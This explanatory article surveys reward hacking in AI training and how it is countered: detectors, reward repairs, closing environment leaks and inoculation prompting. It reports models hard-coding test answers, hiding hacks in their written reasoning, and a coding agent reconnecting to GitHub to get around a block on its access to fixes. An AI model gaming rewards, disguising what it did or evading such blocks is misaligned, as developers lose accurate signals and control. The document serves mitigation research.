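When hacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most of a detector's flags false. Suppose one transcript in a hundred contains a hack, and the detector catches 90 per cent of hacks but wrongly flags 3.5 per cent of honest transcripts. About four in five of its flags will be false, so someone has to read the flagged transcripts before concluding that the reward is at fault.

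A trained detector may not work on new data. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on all but one of six datasets, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. AUROC improved on five datasets but fell from 86.9 to 72.9 per cent on the sixth. An engineer therefore needs labelled examples from a run to know whether to trust a detector on it.

Small specialised detectors can be very cheap. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a 14-million-parameter network on a laptop in 15 hours. Its AUROC was 94.7 per cent, compared with 95.1 per cent for a GPT-5.4 judge. They roughly estimate that the network costs about a millionth of a dollar per transcript and the judge about a cent.

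The smaller detector relies heavily on the agent's written reasoning. At a threshold that flags 5 per cent of honest transcripts, it caught 83 per cent of hacks with the reasoning and 9 per cent without it. A version trained without the reasoning caught 23 per cent. Larger language-model judges on the same benchmark also caught fewer hacks without the reasoning, 44 per cent instead of 62.

An agent's written reasoning doesn't reliably show what it did. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained four coding models under prompts that ranged from requesting hacks to prohibiting them. Prohibitions delayed and reduced hacking but didn't prevent it, and the models' reasoning often hid or disguised hacks that were in the code. One model could still identify these hacks as reward hacking, but described its own use of them as preventing reward hacking.

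Labels based on a model's behaviour can help detect reward hacking. *hacktrace* (2026) detects hacks while a model is writing code, with an AUROC of about 99 per cent when comparing attempts at the same problem. When the model couldn't edit the tests, detectors trained on what it tried to do were 5 to 15 points better at separating failed hacks from honest failures than detectors trained on outcomes. Failed hacks can reveal a tendency to hack before it affects the reward. Penalising visible signs of hacking during training can teach a model to conceal it, as Rogero notes, so at least one detector should not be used in the reward.

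### A stable run that standard mitigations did not fix

Çağatan and Zhao adapted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, into text for language models. In some environments, the agent trains on an observed reward while a hidden reward measures the intended objective. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track, but it gets observed reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. It can keep getting that reward by stepping on and off the same tile.

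Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters were trained using GRPO with a weak KL penalty of 0.01. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter runs, the observed reward settled at about 22 while the hidden reward ended near 0. Completing laps would have earned a hidden reward of about 50. An engineer who could see only the observed reward would have thought training had succeeded. The untrained models had shown no such gap between the two rewards.

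The researchers then tried several standard ways to improve exploration and learning. In Absent Supervisor, where the environment penalises a shortcut only if a supervisor is present, they gave the algorithm feedback on individual steps, prompted the model to explore, and let it see its last ten steps instead of two. None of these stopped the model from settling on the shortcut, although the prompts delayed it. Across the environments, they also added a bonus for more varied choices. A small bonus did not affect the hacking, and one ten times larger made the model incoherent.

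Çağatan and Zhao attribute the hacking to poor exploration, because the models found the nearby reward and never tried the intended behaviour. In Boat Race, though, the reward itself may explain the hacking better. When Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove laps without any training on the task, its observed reward was 24 and its hidden reward was 48. Driving laps therefore seems to earn barely more observed reward than going back and forth, which earns 22. An agent that tried both would have little reason to prefer laps.

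The study didn't test stronger KL penalties, but they probably wouldn't have produced laps either, since the starting models performed near the bottom of the scale. To clearly favour laps, the engineer would have to change what the environment rewards.

### Adding the missing term

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests such a repair on another cleaning robot. The robot moves around a five-by-five grid with four pieces of dirt and a bin. A sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, so covering dirt with a rug earns as much as picking it up. The true reward is the number of pieces delivered to the bin.

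The repair subtracts 2 points each time the robot covers dirt, and 2 more if it ends the episode still holding dirt. Covering a piece therefore gains 1 point from the sensor but loses 2, so it scores worse than leaving the dirt alone. The table shows each robot's behaviour after training.

| Measure | Sensor reward only | With the added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor count | 23 | 23 |
| Pieces delivered, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |
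| Pieces covered | 2 | 0 |

The identical sensor counts give no sign that one robot does useful work and the other doesn't. Osei shows why the added cost separates them. Each piece that stops registering as dirty is either delivered, covered or still in the robot's hands at the end. Over an episode,

gain in sensor count = pieces delivered + pieces covered + pieces still held

Subtracting the last two terms once leaves exactly the number of pieces delivered. The added penalty therefore supplies what the proxy lacked, without giving the robot the true reward. If the designer instead enforces a hard limit of K covered or undelivered pieces, the number delivered is at least the sensor gain minus K. The experiment used the penalty, so it doesn't have this guarantee.

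The repaired robot still ended its test episode holding one undelivered piece, so the penalty removed the covering but not the whole gap. (The published figures for the unrepaired robot are also off by one, because a final count of 23 implies that three pieces stopped registering as dirty, not two.)

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. The repaired robot trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of every training batch came from demonstrations of genuine cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote those demonstrations, and the robot's true performance fell back towards that of the unrepaired one. The penalty removed the incentive to cover dirt, but the robot seems to have needed examples to learn the longer task of delivering it. The result also comes from a single room layout. Finally, the method depends on the designer knowing every way to fool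 the sensor, which is much harder for an agent with a command line than for a robot on a grid with six actions.

### Closing the loophole in the environment

When a reward is reasonable but the environment leaks the answer, engineers can remove the leak. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on real software bugs. The copies of the software projects could contain later versions that included the fix, so the developers removed the links, branches and tags that led to those versions.

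This worked until later in training, when the agent learned to reconnect its copy to GitHub, which hosts the projects, or to download the history with other commands. The agent needed the internet to install software and read documentation, so the developers couldn't cut it off entirely. They blocked any command that contained both a link to a code repository and a word such as "git", "curl" or "wget", and told the agent why the command had failed.

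They then read transcripts and found that the new rule had effectively eliminated the hacking. During training with the blocker, the average number of turns the agent took per task rose from 50 to 130, which they interpret as a growing ability to do long coding tasks. The report gives no hacking rate before or after the repair, and a rule that matches particular words could miss a download written another way. Rogero describes agents that looked for copies of the answers on other sites after losing one source.

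Answers can also leak from inside the environment. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that agents copied solutions from build files and duplicate source code folders. Its developers removed these copies, project history that revealed solutions, and installed versions of the target software. They also restored the protected test files before scoring, so an agent's changes to them couldn't affect its reward.

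The cost of environment repair is mostly engineering time, repeated whenever the agent finds another route.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting leaves the loophole open but is meant to limit what the model learns from using it. During training, developers use a prompt that permits or requests the unwanted behaviour. The model learns to associate the behaviour with that prompt, and shows it much less often once developers remove the prompt. An example prompt in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tells the model to hack whenever it can because this helps the developers test their environments. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026), Anthropic used the method in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

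*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested for reward hacking on arithmetic puzzles in which the model could edit the program that checked its answer. When the prompt hinted at this loophole, two Qwen models exploited it nearly every time during training. When the researchers removed the hint at test time, the hacking almost disappeared.

But the model keeps the behaviour, and a user may be able to bring it back with a similar prompt. Africa and Holmes tried to prevent this by replacing the English prompt with a new token that they train to stand for the unwanted behaviour and remove before deployment. In one experiment, they fine-tuned models on programming answers hard-coded to pass the tests. The table shows how often the models hard-coded answers to new problems, under ordinary prompts and when asked to do so.

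| Fine-tuning | Qwen, ordinary | Qwen, asked | OLMo, ordinary | OLMo, asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 31.5% | not reported | 40.1% |
| No inoculation | 96.3% | 96.1% | 87.1% | 93.6% |
| English prompt | 4.9% | 75.6% | 5.7% | 80.9% |
| Removable token | 4.4% | 29.7% | 5.6% | 10.4% |

Both inoculated versions also trained on some clean examples. They look almost equally safe under ordinary prompts but differ greatly when asked for the behaviour. The token was less effective on a third model, Gemma, which hard-coded 97 per cent of answers when asked before fine-tuning and still hard-coded 74 per cent afterwards. The method failed in tests on sycophancy and harassment. In a separate experiment with reckless sports advice, an attacker with access to the model's weights could restore much of the behaviour in two of the three models.

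These figures come from supervised fine-tuning, and Africa and Holmes cite work in which inoculation gave only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. Inoculation also does not make the reward more accurate. A model that hacks nearly every training problem, as in *Countdown-Code*, gets almost no practice at solving problems honestly. Inoculation can limit the spread of a hack that developers failed to remove, but they still need to repair the reward or the environment for the model to learn the task.
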